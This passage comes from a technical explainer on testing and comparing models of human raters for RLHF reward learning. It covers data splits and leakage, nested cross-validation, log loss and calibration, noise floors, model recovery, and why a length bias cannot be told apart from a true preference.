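| Pairs | Keep all labels on a pair together | Predicting new comparisons of answers to familiar prompts |
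| Prompts | Keep all answers to a prompt together | Predicting labels on new requests of the same kind |
| Raters | Keep all of a rater's labels together | Predicting people who have not labeled before |
| Policy | Keep all answers from one system together | Predicting labels on answers from a system that has changed |

Splitting by policy most closely matches RLHF, where training keeps changing the system that writes the answers. It also discards the most data, because the two answers in a pair can come from different chatbots, and holding out one chatbot means removing every pair in which it appears from the fitting data. Verhoeven and colleagues found that reward models learned which chatbots tend to win. A random split would miss this problem because the same chatbots would have written the test answers.

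### How test labels leak

Leakage happens when the fitting data contain information about the test labels that the developer won't have in actual use. In an invented dataset, three raters give six labels on three prompts, each with one pair of answers.

| Label | Prompt | Rater | Random split | Split by prompt | Split by rater |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Presentation | Ana | fit | fit | fit |
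| 2 | Presentation | Ben | test | fit | fit |
| 3 | Recipe | Ana | fit | fit | fit |
| 4 | Recipe | Cara | fit | fit | test |
| 5 | Refund | Ben | fit | test | fit |
| 6 | Refund | Cara | test | test | test |

Under the random split, a model can predict Ben's label on the presentation answers by repeating Ana's. The split by prompt prevents this, but Ben and Cara still appear in both the training and test sets. If the model has learned from the recipe answers that Cara likes short ones, it can use that to predict her label on the refund answers. The split by rater prevents this, but the two sets share prompts again. To test on a new prompt and a new rater together, the developer would fit on labels 1, 2 and 3, test on label 6, and throw away labels 4 and 5.

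Leakage helps flexible candidates most, so it can change the ranking as well as the scores. In Knox and colleagues' data, some pairs had more than one label, and splitting the labels into random folds would put some of those pairs in both the training and test sets. This could hardly affect a rule with one fitted number, which can't memorize pairs, but it could help a large reward model, which can memorize thousands.

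All the pairs from one ranking should go on the same side of the split. If a rater ranks A above B and B above C, the label "A over C" follows, so fitting on the first two pairs reveals the third. Chatbots also give the same refusal to many different prompts, so a new prompt can come with a pair of answers already used in fitting. Some developers create duplicates themselves. Knox and colleagues doubled their data for reward learning by adding a copy of each label with the two clips swapped, so that the model could not learn to favor one side of the screen. Anyone who does this before splitting will put swapped copies of fitting labels into the test set.

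### The generalization criterion

Even after a clean split by prompt, both sets of prompts usually come from the same source. The 2008 choice competition had this limit too, because one program drew all the problems at random. Busemeyer and Wang (2000), in *Model Comparisons and Model Selections Based on Generalization Criterion Methodology*, proposed a harder test. The researcher fits each model under one set of conditions, freezes its parameters, predicts behavior under deliberately different conditions, and chooses the model that predicts best. The test has no separate penalty for extra parameters, because a parameter that only helped fit the old conditions has no built-in advantage in the new ones.

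The noise and lapse candidates from the leap-year example show why the test conditions have to differ from the fitting conditions. Cross-validation on a million pairs with a reward difference of 2 would barely separate the candidates, because their predictions for those pairs are nearly the same. If the developer freezes both and tests them on pairs as easy as the leap-year question, their predicted rates of rater mistakes clearly differ. The results are easiest to interpret when the reward is known, because otherwise a bad prediction could come from the reward model failing on the new pairs.

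The most useful new conditions to test are probably ones the developer expects to meet. For RLHF, that could mean fitting the model to answers the chatbot gave before training and testing it on answers from a later stage. People may judge differently in a very different setting, as the students did when they learned the odds from experience, so a model that fails there may still have described the original setting well.

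### Tuning, locking and repeating

Each candidate has settings, such as the size of the reward model and the number of passes over the labels. If a developer uses test scores to choose these settings, the final score will overstate how well the model predicts new labels, because the developer picked the ones that did best on the test set.

Nested cross-validation separates tuning from testing. Suppose the developer divides the prompts into five parts and wants to compare ten settings. The developer sets one part aside and runs a smaller cross-validation on the other four, fitting each setting to three parts and scoring it on the fourth, until each of the four has been used for scoring. The developer then refits the candidate with the best setting on all four parts and scores it once on the part set aside. Repeating this for each of the five parts takes 5 × (10 × 4 + 1) = 205 fits per candidate.

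Training 205 times is easy for a rule with three weights but hard for a large language model. Li's *Kaggle 4th Place Solution LMSYS Chatbot Arena Human Preference Predictions* describes an entry to a 2024 contest on predicting votes between chatbot answers. The first phase of training took about ten hours on four high-end processors, so 205 runs would take about 85 days. Li's team divided the data into 20 parts but trained only once, on 19 of them, and checked the model on the remaining part.

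Knox and colleagues saved human labels in another way. They tuned their reward-learning programs on simulated labels, which they could generate because they knew the reward. They also stopped training when the loss on the training labels was lowest, without checking held-out labels. They saw no overfitting with a reward made of six numbers, but they advise using held-out labels for more complex rewards.

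A developer who dislikes the result of nested cross-validation can still change the candidates and run it again. To prevent this, the developer needs a locked test set, which nobody scores a candidate on until the candidates, the measure and the rules for excluding raters are final. The exclusion rules matter because they can favor a candidate. Knox and colleagues set the pass mark for their comprehension test after looking at the distribution of scores, which is harmless if nobody has yet compared the candidates on the affected labels. They also collected a second batch of pairs after seeing the first results. They did this to help partial return, which had done badly, so the change made regret's win more convincing.

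Some pairs in the locked set should be labeled by many raters. With one label per pair, a log loss of 0.61 could come from a poor model of raters who agree, or from a perfect model of raters who split 70 to 30 on every pair. Twenty raters per pair would estimate each split with a standard error of about 10 percentage points, and 100 such pairs would take 2,000 labels. The developer should pick these pairs at random, because choosing close pairs would exaggerate how much raters disagree. Asking some raters again a few days later would help separate lasting disagreement between raters from inconsistency within each rater, as Saravanan and colleagues propose.

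### Many entrants, one test set

Scoring many competition entries on the same labels makes the best one look more accurate than it is, a problem that a single careful developer doesn't have. Suppose 100 entries are all 70% accurate, and the organizers score them on the same 1,000 labels. If their errors are independent, the best one will appear to be between 73% and 74% accurate through luck alone. Real entries make many of the same errors, which reduces the effect, but entrants who can see their scores and resubmit can increase it by keeping changes that raised their scores by luck.

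According to *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026), repeated scoring slowly leaks information about the test data, even if nobody releases the data. Its example is ARC Prize, a contest for AI systems that solve visual puzzles. By 2024, the contest's organizers had reported about 10,000 scores on the same 100 private tasks. To limit such leaks, Kaggle, a website that hosts machine learning contests, divides the test set into a public part, used to score entrants during the contest, and a private part, used to decide the final ranking.

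With log loss, test labels can leak quickly. *Climbing the Kaggle Leaderboard by Exploiting the Log-Loss Oracle* (2017) shows how an entrant can work them out from the scores. In a simple version, the entrant predicts 50% for every pair except three, and gives answer A a 73%, 88% and 98% chance of winning those. These probabilities correspond to log-odds of 1, 2 and 4. If the rater chose B, the loss on that pair is higher by its log-odds than if the rater had chosen A. The entrant multiplies the average loss by the number of pairs and subtracts the total that would result if A had won all three. A remainder of 5 can only be 1 + 4, so B won the first and third pairs. Every combination gives a different remainder, so one score reveals three labels.

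The 2017 attack produced a perfect score on the first-stage leaderboard of a contest on cervical cancer screening, which put it fourth out of 848. That stage was mainly for information, so the attack didn't decide the contest. The attack can still work when organizers round the scores or hide which labels count toward them. The choice competitions used a simpler defense, which was to give entrants no test scores before the deadline.

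Choosing the best of many attempts also biases leaderboards that rank chatbots. *The Leaderboard Illusion* found that a few companies tested many private versions of their chatbots on Chatbot Arena, a public website where users vote between answers from two unnamed chatbots. One company tested 27. If all 27 were equally good, the highest score would overstate its chatbot's quality by about two standard errors. LMArena, which runs the website, replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that any company may submit as many versions as capacity allows. Equal access is fairer but doesn't remove the bias. New votes on the released version would reduce the bias because they weren't used to choose that version.

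### The contests to predict Chatbot Arena votes

Two public contests asked entrants to predict votes from the same website. LMSYS (2024), the research group that ran the arena at the time, offered 100,000 dollars in prizes with Kaggle. Entrants got more than 55,000 conversations with over 70 chatbots, along with the users' votes, and had to predict 25,000 hidden votes. For each hidden vote, they gave the probabilities that A would win, that B would win and that the user would call a tie. Predictions were scored by log loss, which is 1.10 for someone who always gives each outcome a probability of one third.

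Few of the 1,849 teams did much better than that. CLIST, a website that tracks programming contests, lists a score of 0.99 for 79th place and 1.09 for 1,231st. A log loss of 0.99 corresponds to a typical probability of 37% for the vote that occurred, compared with 33% for guessing. The top entries had ample computing power. According to Golubev's *Chatbot Arena Human Preference Predictions*, the winner trained a language model with about 70 billion parameters on five different splits of the data. For each split, the winner then trained a smaller model to reproduce the large model's probabilities, and averaged the five small models into one.

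We can't tell how much of the remaining error is noise, because hardly any pair has a second label. Users bring their own questions to the arena and vote on their own conversations. Li's entry gives a hint of the noise in two kinds of easy pair, for which the team set fixed predictions after looking at the training data. When one answer was blank, they gave the other an 88% chance of winning, a tie 8% and the blank answer 4%. When the answers were identical, they gave a tie an 88% chance. Some users apparently vote for a blank answer, or for one of two identical texts, which is evidence for including lapses in a rater model. The identical pairs are also a problem for the Rao-Kupper model of ties, which needs a margin of about 2.75 to produce 88% ties. With that margin, only half of users would pick the better answer even when it was 2.75 points ahead.

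Test data could have leaked into training in several ways during the contest. Li's team added 33,000 extra conversations after removing duplicates, probably from a set of that size that LMSYS (2023) had already made public. Organizers who release votes must keep them out of later test sets. Another team, in *This Repo is for Kaggle*, split its data so that duplicates would not appear in both the training and validation sets. Voters can also overlap between sets. LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Conversation Dataset Release* (2024) reports about 53,000 votes from 19,000 internet addresses in the arena's first three months, or nearly three votes per address. A random split of those votes would put many of the same people on both sides.

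It is less clear whether anyone exploited a leak. Golubev, whose team finished 33rd, mentions a "significant shake-up" in the final ranking, which could have come from overfitting to the public scores or just from small gaps between teams. *This Repo is for Kaggle* blames "malicious people" for ruining the contest but doesn't explain what they did.

The second contest ran from November 2024 to February 2025 for WSDM, a conference on web search and data mining. It offered 50,000 dollars in prizes and used conversations in many languages. The organizers wanted programs that could stand in for human raters without the known biases of language models used as judges, such as favoring the first answer or the longer one. This time they scored entries by accuracy. ohmatheus, in *Kaggle_WSDMCup_Multilingual_Chatbot_Arena*, reported an accuracy of 68.8% when the leader had 70.9%, and CLIST lists 68%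 for 297th place. The leader and the 297th team were so close that differences between neighboring entries are weak evidence of which method is better.

Both contests compared programs that predict votes, which is a different task from comparing rater models. The 2024 winner's program, which wath5 shared on the model-hosting site Hugging Face, takes a question with both answers and returns three probabilities. It doesn't give each answer a separate reward, so nobody could use it directly to test the logistic rule against a rival. The organizers could fix this with a small change to the format, requiring each entry to give every answer a reward without seeing the other answer and then turn the two rewards into probabilities by a stated rule. They could also supply the rewards themselves and let entrants compete on the rule alone, so that a better reward model couldn't make up for a worse rater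 model.

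## Scoring predictions and judging the margin between models

The first of the two contests to predict Chatbot Arena votes used log loss as its score, and the second used accuracy. Accuracy is also the main score for reward models, as *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) notes. Accuracy is easy to understand, but it can't tell most of the candidate rater models apart.

### Accuracy and log loss

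Accuracy depends only on which answer a model gives a probability above 50%. Under the logistic rule, this is the answer with the higher reward, and adding lapses or a positive noise multiplier doesn't change that. With the same rewards, all these candidates therefore have the same accuracy on any set of labels.

Suppose a large group of raters judges three pairs of answers, and two models predict the share who prefer the first answer in each pair.

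| | Pair 1 | Pair 2 | Pair 3 | Expected accuracy | Expected log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True share | 90% | 60% | 50% | 67% | 0.564 |
| Model A | 80% | 60% | 50% | 67% | 0.576 |
| Model B | 99% | 55% | 45% | 67% | 0.615 |
| Coin toss | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0.693 |

Both models favor the majority's answer wherever there is a majority, so each gets 90% of the labels right on pair 1, 60% on pair 2 and 50% on pair 3. The average is 67%, and even a model that predicted the true shares could not score higher.

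Log loss separates the two models, mainly because of pair 1. Model A's expected loss there is 0.9 × 0.22 + 0.1 × 1.61 = 0.36, and model B's is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 4.61 = 0.47. B's loss is almost zero when a rater picks the popular answer, but it is 4.61 for the one rater in ten who picks the other answer, which B gave a 1% chance.

### Proper scores

A score is proper if forecasters get the best expected result by reporting the probability they believe. It is strictly proper if any other report gives a worse expected result. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) treats scores as rewards, so higher is better. Most later work reverses the sign, according to *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025). Log loss follows the later convention, so lower is better.

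Some reasonable-looking scores are improper, such as the average probability that a model gave to the labels that occurred. If 70% of raters prefer an answer, a prediction of 70% scores 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58 on average, while a prediction of 100% scores 0.70. Choosing models by this score would therefore favor exaggerated predictions.

Log loss doesn't have this problem. If a share $q$ of raters prefers the first answer and the model predicts $p$, the expected loss is

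$$-q\ln p-(1-q)\ln(1-p).$$

If $p$ is the predicted probability and $q$ is the true share, the slope of the expected log loss in $p$ is $-q/p+(1-q)/(1-p)$. This is zero only at $p=q$, so only predicting the true share gives the lowest expected loss, which makes log loss strictly proper. Squared error is also strictly proper, because its expected value is $q(1-q)+(p-q)^2$. Accuracy is proper but not strictly proper. If the true share is 60%, predicting 60% gives the highest expected accuracy, but so does predicting 99%.

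Every strictly proper score makes the true share the best prediction, but these scores can rank wrong predictions differently. On pair 1, where the true share is 90%, model B's prediction of 99% is closer than model A's 80%. B therefore has the lower squared error, but it has the higher log loss. Log loss is probably the better guide for rater models. Under the logistic rule, the true share implies a reward difference of 2.2, and B's prediction, which implies 4.6, is much further off than A's, which implies 1.4. The drawback of log loss is that a few labels can decide the result. If a rater clicks the wrong button and the model gave that label a 0.1% chance, the loss on that label is 6.9, about the same as the total loss from predicting 50% on ten labels. A developer who reports both scores can see whether a model's lead depends on a few surprising labels.

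### Calibration

A model is calibrated if its probabilities match how often raters choose each answer. When it gives an answer an 80% chance, for example, raters should choose that answer about 80% of the time. Gneiting and Raftery contrast calibration with sharpness, which is how close the probabilities are to 0% or 100%, and argue that forecasts should be as sharp as possible while staying calibrated.

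A perfectly calibrated model can still predict worse than an overconfident one. Over the three pairs, 67% of labels go to the first answer, so a model that predicts 67% every time is perfectly calibrated. Its log loss is 0.637, which is worse than that of the overconfident model B.

Calibration is more useful for finding out what is wrong with a model. A developer can group the predictions into bands and compare the average prediction in each band with the share of raters who chose that answer. If only 90% of raters choose the favored answer when the model predicts 99%, but predictions in the lower bands match the raters' choices, the model may need a lapse rate. *Calibrated Preference Learning* (2026) applied a similar check to the reward models on RewardBench 2. Models with higher leaderboard scores tended to be better calibrated, but not always.

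### Completeness

It is hard to interpret a log loss of 0.576 without knowing how predictable the raters are. Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Completeness of Theories*, make the point with accuracy. A success rate of 55% would be remarkable for predicting whether a stock will rise and terrible for predicting the position of a planet. They propose to measure how much of the possible improvement a model achieves:

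$$\text{completeness}=\frac{\text{error of a naive baseline}-\text{error of the model}}{\text{error of the baseline}-\text{noise floor}}.$$

Under log loss, with a coin toss as the baseline, model A's completeness is (0.693 − 0.576)/(0.693 − 0.564), or about 0.91, and model B's is about 0.60. Under squared error, they are 0.94 and 0.92, so A's large lead comes almost entirely from the choice of score.

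Fudenberg and colleagues applied the measure to 8,906 certainty equivalents that 179 Zurich students gave for 50 lotteries. The naive baseline, which predicted each lottery's average payoff, had a squared error of 103.8. Prospect theory had an error of 67.4, and the lowest achievable error was about 65.6, so it was 95% complete. Expected utility theory was 11% complete. On another task, predicting the coin flips people make up when they try to be random, the best model was only 24% complete. A low figure is a reason to look for patterns that the model misses. When a model is nearly complete, better predictions need new information, such as who is choosing.

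Meteorologists use a similar ratio, the skill score, but they usually compare forecasts with perfect foresight instead of a noise floor. On that scale model A would get only 0.17, because nobody can foresee which raters will dissent. Gneiting and Raftery warn that skill scores are generally improper even when the underlying score is proper. This happens when the benchmarks depend on the outcomes the forecaster is predicting. A coin toss always has a log loss of 0.693. If the developer also estimates the noise floor from other labels and uses the same floor for every model, completeness ranks models just as log loss does.

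### Estimating the noise floor from repeated labels

If we knew the true share $q$ for each pair, the log loss floor would be the average of $-q\ln q-(1-q)\ln(1-q)$. Developers usually have only a few labels per pair, and small groups often agree by chance, so using the observed shares makes the floor too low. Two raters agree 52% of the time on the pair that splits 60 to 40, and when they do, the formula gives a floor of 0 instead of 0.67.

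With $n$ raters per pair, the estimated floor is too low by roughly $1/(2n)$. For 20 raters that is 0.025, about twice the distance between model A and the true floor. Without a correction, A's completeness would appear to be 0.76 instead of 0.91. Adding $1/(2n)$ to the estimate removes most of the error when there are many raters, but this correction is unreliable with two or three.

Squared error has a floor of $q(1-q)$ on each pair. Two randomly chosen raters disagree with probability $2q(1-q)$, so half the disagreement rate is an unbiased estimate of the floor, even with only two labels per pair. In the example, raters disagree 38.7% of the time, so the estimated floor is 0.193.

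For accuracy, *Is the Performance of My Deep Network Too Good to Be True?* (2022) shows that the average of the smaller share in each pair is an unbiased estimate of the lowest possible error rate, if the shares are exact. Shares computed from only a few labels bias this estimate too. According to *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration* (2025), adding labels can shrink the bias faster than earlier work suggested, depending on how clearly the two classes separate.

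Using the same labels to estimate the noise floor and to score the models is circular. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (2026) avoids this by dividing each item's raters into two groups, using one group's labels to set the limit and the other's to score the models. If a model beats the limit by more than chance allows, the paper treats the result as a sign of leaked labels, a bad estimate or mismatched procedures, and never as superhuman performance. Developers estimating a noise floor for raters could adopt the same rule.

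### How often raters agree

Raters almost always agree when they check facts. In *MKA* (2026), a benchmark of AI agents on professional tasks, pairs of experts gave the same verdict on 99.8% of pass-or-fail criteria, such as whether a computed value was correct. Raters agree much less about preferences. *TaP* (2025) reports nearly 80% agreement on pairs of chatbot answers, compared with 60–75% in earlier work. Experts comparing work products for *GDPval* (2025), OpenAI's test of AI on tasks from many occupations, agreed 71% of the time. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), people agreed only 56% of the time on which of two arguments was more persuasive.

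A model's accuracy can exceed these agreement rates, although people often read them as ceilings. Suppose two raters who have to choose a side agree on 71% of pairs. If every pair splits about 82 to 18, a perfect model would be 82% accurate and have a log loss of 0.47. If raters are unanimous on 42% of pairs and evenly split on the rest, a perfect model would be 71% accurate and have a log loss of 0.40. Both cases give the same agreement rate, so a developer needs several labels per pair to find out which is closer to the truth. A model can also agree with a majority vote more often than two people agree with each other. The language model that judged arguments in *STATe-of-Thoughts* agreed with the majority 72% of the time.

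Allowing ties makes raters seem to disagree more. In *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026), a study of AI-generated research ideas, two people gave the same judgment 44% of the time and opposite judgments only 10% of the time. In most of their disagreements, one person had a preference and the other called a tie. A noise floor for labels that include ties therefore doesn't apply to forced choices.

Researchers often report Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, but it is less useful for setting a noise floor. In *PairPref* (2026), one annotator accepted all 200 items in a check and the other accepted 199. They agreed 99.5% of the time, but kappa was 0 because two people who accept nearly everything would agree that often by chance. Filtering labels can also raise kappa. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports a weighted kappa of 0.89 after keeping the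 three most similar labels for each pair and dropping pairs on which even those three differed widely. This may produce cleaner training data, but it removes the disagreement that a noise floor should measure.

Few published datasets have enough repeated labels. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) describes two, MultiPref with four labels per pair and HelpSteer2 with three to five. In HelpSteer2, raters clearly disagreed about which answer was better in 24% of examples. The Community Alignment dataset is more suitable for comparing models of raters because it has 2,582 prompts with at least ten raters each (*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, 2025).

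The floor may also depend on who the raters are. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) compared MultiPref's two labels from experts with its two from crowd workers. On the 2,885 pairs where both groups were unanimous, the groups chose opposite winners 9.2% of the time. This could happen even if experts and crowd workers had the same preferences, because two raters can agree by luck. If all the raters came from one population that split 82 to 18 on every pair, we would expect about 9%. Developers should still estimate the floor from the kind of raters whose labels they want to predict.

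### Restrictiveness

A model can be nearly complete because it describes people well or because it could have fitted almost anything. Fudenberg, Gao and Liang (2020), in *How Flexible is that Functional Form?*, separate these explanations with a measure called restrictiveness. They generate random datasets that satisfy a few basic conditions, such as that people prefer more money to less, and fit the model to each one. For a random dataset $f$, the discrepancy is

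$$\delta_f=\frac{\text{distance from } f \text{ to the model's best fit}}{\text{distance from } f \text{ to the naive baseline}}.$$

Restrictiveness is the average discrepancy. It is 0 for a model that fits every random dataset perfectly and 1 for one that never improves on the baseline. The researchers tested versions of prospect theory with more and fewer parameters on the Zurich students' answers for lotteries with gains.

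| Parameters in the model | Completeness | Restrictiveness |
|---|---|---|
| One for payoffs, two for probabilities | 0.95 | 0.29 |
| Two for probabilities | 0.91 | 0.49 |
| One for payoffs, one for probabilities | 0.84 | 0.43 |
| One for payoffs (expected utility theory) | 0.18 | 0.81 |

The full model's 95% completeness on real data is less impressive than it looks, because the model would have averaged 71% on random data. The version with only the two probability parameters is almost as accurate and rules out much more. It is also more accurate and more restrictive than the other two-parameter version, so the number of parameters is a poor measure of flexibility.

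For rater models, restrictiveness depends on which answers the raters compared. If each answer appears in only one pair and can have any reward, the logistic rule can reproduce any set of shares, so its restrictiveness is 0. Now suppose raters compare A with B, B with C, and C with A, and 80% prefer the first answer each time. The logistic rule can do no better than giving all three answers equal rewards, so its discrepancy is 1. The rule that gives each answer a vector fits these shares perfectly, and with two numbers per answer it can fit almost any other three shares. A good fit to sets of three answers would therefore be some evidence for the logistic rule but almost none for the vector rule.

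*Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories* (Einsiedler, 2026) points out that out-of-sample testing doesn't remove this problem, because researchers still fit the model to similar data before the test. Einsiedler instead takes each theory's parameters from earlier studies. Prospect theory kept 66% of the completeness it had when fitted, and expected utility theory kept 85%. Disappointment aversion, in which people especially dislike results worse than they expected, kept 3%. A developer could test rater models in the same way by fixing the lapse rate at Christiano and colleagues' 10%, or the weight of losses at the 2.25 from prospect theory, before seeing any labels.

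### Is the margin larger than chance?

Even with the right score, one model can beat another by luck. The most direct check is to subtract one model's loss from the other's on each label, average these paired differences, and divide their standard deviation by the square root of the number of labels to get the standard error of the average. Fudenberg, Gao and Liang use such differences to calculate the standard error of completeness.

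Scoring both models on the same labels cancels part of the noise, because both do badly on the same surprising labels. In the three-pair example, model A leads by 0.039 per label, and the differences have a standard deviation of 0.56. The lead reaches two standard errors after about 820 labels. If the developer scored the models on two separate sets of labels, each set would need about 1,900. Most of the evidence comes from labels for the unpopular answer in pair 1, which make up one label in 30, so a small test set may contain too few of them to show which model is better.

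This calculation assumes that labels are independent, which they rarely are. A rater who likes short answers will produce many similar errors, and so will a prompt that confuses everyone. Suppose 100 raters each give 20 labels, and the loss differences for any two labels from the same rater have a correlation of 0.1. The variance of the average loss difference is then 1 + 19 × 0.1 = 2.9 times as large as for independent labels, so the 2,000 labels give about as much precision as 690 independent ones.

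A clustered bootstrap accounts for this. The developer randomly draws new lists of raters and prompts from the original ones, with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all. Each label then counts as many times as its rater was drawn multiplied by the number of times its prompt was drawn. The developer repeats this several thousand times, recalculating the average difference each time, and takes the middle 95% of the results as the interval for the margin. This method tends to make the interval too wide when clustering has little effect, but that is safer than making it too narrow.

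Published studies usually resample along only one dimension of the data. *MKA* draws whole tasks, *PairPref* draws whole clusters 5,000 times, and Jha draws items, using the same items for both sets of labels. With many prompts but only a few dozen raters, resampling prompts alone can make a lead look much more certain than it is. The bootstrap also treats the fitted models as fixed, so the developer has to refit the candidates on different samples to find out whether a lead would hold with new training labels.

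### What to do with a tie

Close results are common, and in the 2018 choice competition 14 entries were not significantly worse than the winner. The interval for the difference in log loss shows whether the models are really close or the data are just too few. Suppose the developer decided in advance that a difference of 0.005 is too small to matter. An interval from −0.002 to 0.002 then shows that the models predict about equally well. An interval from −0.03 to 0.05 is too wide to rule out a meaningful advantage for either model, so the developer should collect more labels, preferably on pairs where the models disagree.

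If the models predict equally well, restrictiveness can break the tie. Fudenberg, Gao and Liang suggest ranking models by completeness first and restrictiveness second, as one of several ways to combine the measures. Taken literally, this rule would rank one model above another for a completeness lead of 0.0001, so it makes more sense to group models with negligible differences before applying it. The developer can also average the models' predictions, which often works well when prediction is the only goal but doesn't determine which reward to use in training. When tied models imply clearly different rewards, the developer should keep them and compare the policies they produce.

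### Information criteria and Bayes factors

There are ways to compare models without setting labels aside. The Akaike information criterion (AIC) and the Bayesian information criterion (BIC) add a penalty for parameters to a measure of fit:

$$\text{AIC}=2k-2\ln\hat{L},\qquad \text{BIC}=k\ln n-2\ln\hat{L}.$$

Here $k$ is the number of fitted parameters, $n$ is the number of labels, and $\hat{L}$ is the probability the fitted model gives to all the labels jointly. Lower values are better. BIC has the larger penalty when there are eight or more labels.

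A Bayes factor compares models by the probability each assigned to the labels before fitting. For a model with parameters, this is the average of that probability over a prior, a distribution that describes which parameter values seemed plausible in advance. Einsiedler explains that averaging puts flexible models at a disadvantage because a wide prior includes many values that fit badly, and these lower the average.

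Suppose seven out of ten raters prefer a warm answer to a blunt one. One model predicts that 50% will prefer the warm answer, and the other estimates the share from the labels.

| Method | Coin toss | Fitted share | Better model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log loss on the ten labels | 0.693 | 0.611 | Fitted share |
| Log loss, leaving out one label at a time | 0.693 | 0.735 | Coin toss |
| AIC | 13.9 | 14.2 | Coin toss |
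| BIC | 13.9 | 14.5 | Coin toss |
| Probability of the labels, all shares equally plausible | 0.00098 | 0.00076 | Coin toss |

The second model fits better, but every method that accounts for flexibility slightly favors the coin toss. With 70 raters out of 100, all of these methods would favor the second model. The Bayes factor also depends on the prior. If we had assumed that the share was between 50% and 100%, the second model would have given the ten labels a probability of 0.00134, enough for the Bayes factor to favor it.

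AIC and BIC work best when models have few parameters and there are many labels. The three-weight rule of Knox and colleagues had a log loss 0.025 lower than that of the regret rule. If we treat these cross-validated losses as a measure of fit, the difference lowers $-2\ln\hat{L}$ by about 91 over 1,812 labels. The penalty for two extra parameters is 4 under AIC and 15 under BIC, so the three-weight rule scores better on both criteria, as it does in cross-validation.

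A reward model built on a large language model may have billions of parameters but far fewer training labels. Penalties based on parameter count then have no useful meaning, and averaging over a prior is impractical. AIC also approximates leave-one-label-out cross-validation, so it estimates how well a model predicts another label from the same source. It can't replace a test on new raters, new prompts or answers from a changed policy. Developers can design cross-validation to test any of these, so it is the better default for rater models.

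No selection method is best for every set of candidate models. *The Consistency of Prior Movements Shapes Locomotor Use-Dependent Learning*, a study of how people adapt their walking, simulated data from two models and checked how often each criterion identified the model that had generated the data. BIC did so less often than AIC. A developer can use the same kind of simulation to choose a selection method for rater models.

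### Model recovery

Wilson and Collins (2019), in *Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data*, recommend this kind of check, called model recovery. The developer picks one candidate model with plausible parameter values and uses it to simulate labels for the same pairs, raters and number of judgments as in the real study. The developer then fits every candidate to the simulated labels, using the planned split and score, and records which one scores best. After repeating this many times for each candidate, the developer tabulates how often each model scores best when it generated the labels and how often another model does instead.

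Two of the earlier candidates are a model with a noise multiplier of 0.7 and one in which raters lapse 20% of the time. If the rewards are known and the parameters are fixed, we can calculate how often the more likely of the two would be correct after 100 labels.

| Pairs in the test | Candidate that made the labels | Noise wins | Lapses win |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward difference of 2 | Noise | 52% | 48% |
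| Reward difference of 2 | Lapses | 49% | 51% |
| Reward difference of 6 | Noise | 98% | 2% |
| Reward difference of 6 | Lapses | 2% | 98% |

The procedure almost always picks the right candidate on the easy pairs, but it is hardly better than guessing on the harder ones, so a win there would not show which candidate is right. A real study would do somewhat worse because the developer also has to fit the parameters and perhaps the rewards.

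This check is best run before collecting labels, while the developer can still change the pairs. *Time-resolved dynamic computational modeling of human EEG recordings*, a brain-recording study, tested recovery at settings that made its models' predictions especially similar, so that the result would be conservative. Other studies draw parameters from a broad range, as *Estimation-uncertainty affects decisions with and without learning opportunities* did when it simulated 200 participants per model. For rater models, the best choice is probably a range that includes the values fitted to real labels, because how easily two rules can be distinguished may depend on how noisy the raters are.

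### Reproducing known patterns

Model recovery assumes that one of the candidates produced the labels. Real raters may follow none of them, and the best of several bad models would still score highest. *The Importance of Falsification in Computational Cognitive Modeling* (Palminteri, Wyart and Koechlin, 2017) argues that researchers should therefore simulate the candidates and reject any that can't produce the behavior of interest. BEAST, for example, predicted group choices well even though its simulated people repeated their choices much less often than real people did.

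A developer can also check whether the winning rater model reproduces patterns in the labels. Suppose the interface placed answers on the left or right at random, and raters chose the left one in 56% of 1,000 independent labels. Whatever the rewards are, the plain logistic rule predicts about 50%, with a standard error of 1.6 percentage points. A result of 56% is therefore very unlikely under that rule, even if it has the lowest log loss of all the candidates. Adding a term for position might improve the log loss only slightly, but it would keep the raters' preference for the left side out of the fitted reward.

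The retest that Saravanan and colleagues propose is another check. If people agree with themselves more often than with others, the plain logistic rule with one set of rewards for everyone can't reproduce that pattern.

The developer should choose these patterns before seeing which candidate wins, because afterward it would be easy to pick ones that the favorite happens to reproduce. The patterns should also be large enough to affect the reward or the policy, unlike the smallest of the 14 effects required in the 2015 choice competition. A rater model may still be the best one available even if it fails to reproduce a small effect. But if it counts the effect of screen position as quality, it needs to be fixed before anyone trains a policy on its rewards.

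## Why the better predictor can infer the wrong reward

A developer who adds a term for screen position to a rater model assumes that the raters' preference for the left side is a mistake. The labels don't show this, but the assumption is reasonable because nobody cares which side of the screen a good answer was on. It is less clear whether raters want other features of an answer or mistake them for something they want. Two rater models that differ on this can predict every label equally well.

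### Liking length or mistaking it for quality

Length is a realistic example, since Verhoeven and colleagues found that reward models can learn to favor the longer of two new answers. The raters whose labels trained these models may like detail, or they may be in a hurry and take length as a sign of quality.

Suppose raters compare pairs of equally accurate answers and choose the longer one 73% of the time. If $r$ is the reward of the longer answer minus that of the shorter one, and $\theta$ is a bias toward long answers, then

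$$P(\text{longer} \succ \text{shorter}) = \sigma(r + \theta).$$

Only the sum of $r$ and $\theta$ affects the prediction, so very different explanations fit the labels.

| Explanation | $r$ | $\theta$ | Share choosing the longer answer | Log loss | What the policy should do |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raters like length | 1 | 0 | 73% | 0.58 | Write longer answers |
| Raters mistake length for quality | 0 | 1 | 73% | 0.58 | Ignore length |
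| Raters like short answers but badly misjudge them | −1 | 2 | 73% | 0.58 | Write shorter answers |

The three explanations would tie on any test set, even one with new raters, new prompts or answers from a new policy. AIC and BIC also can't separate the first two, because both explanations have one fitted number. Researchers who try to recover hidden causes from text or images face a similar obstacle. According to *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (2025), such causes generally can't be identified, even when they are independent of each other.

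### Every reward fits every behavior

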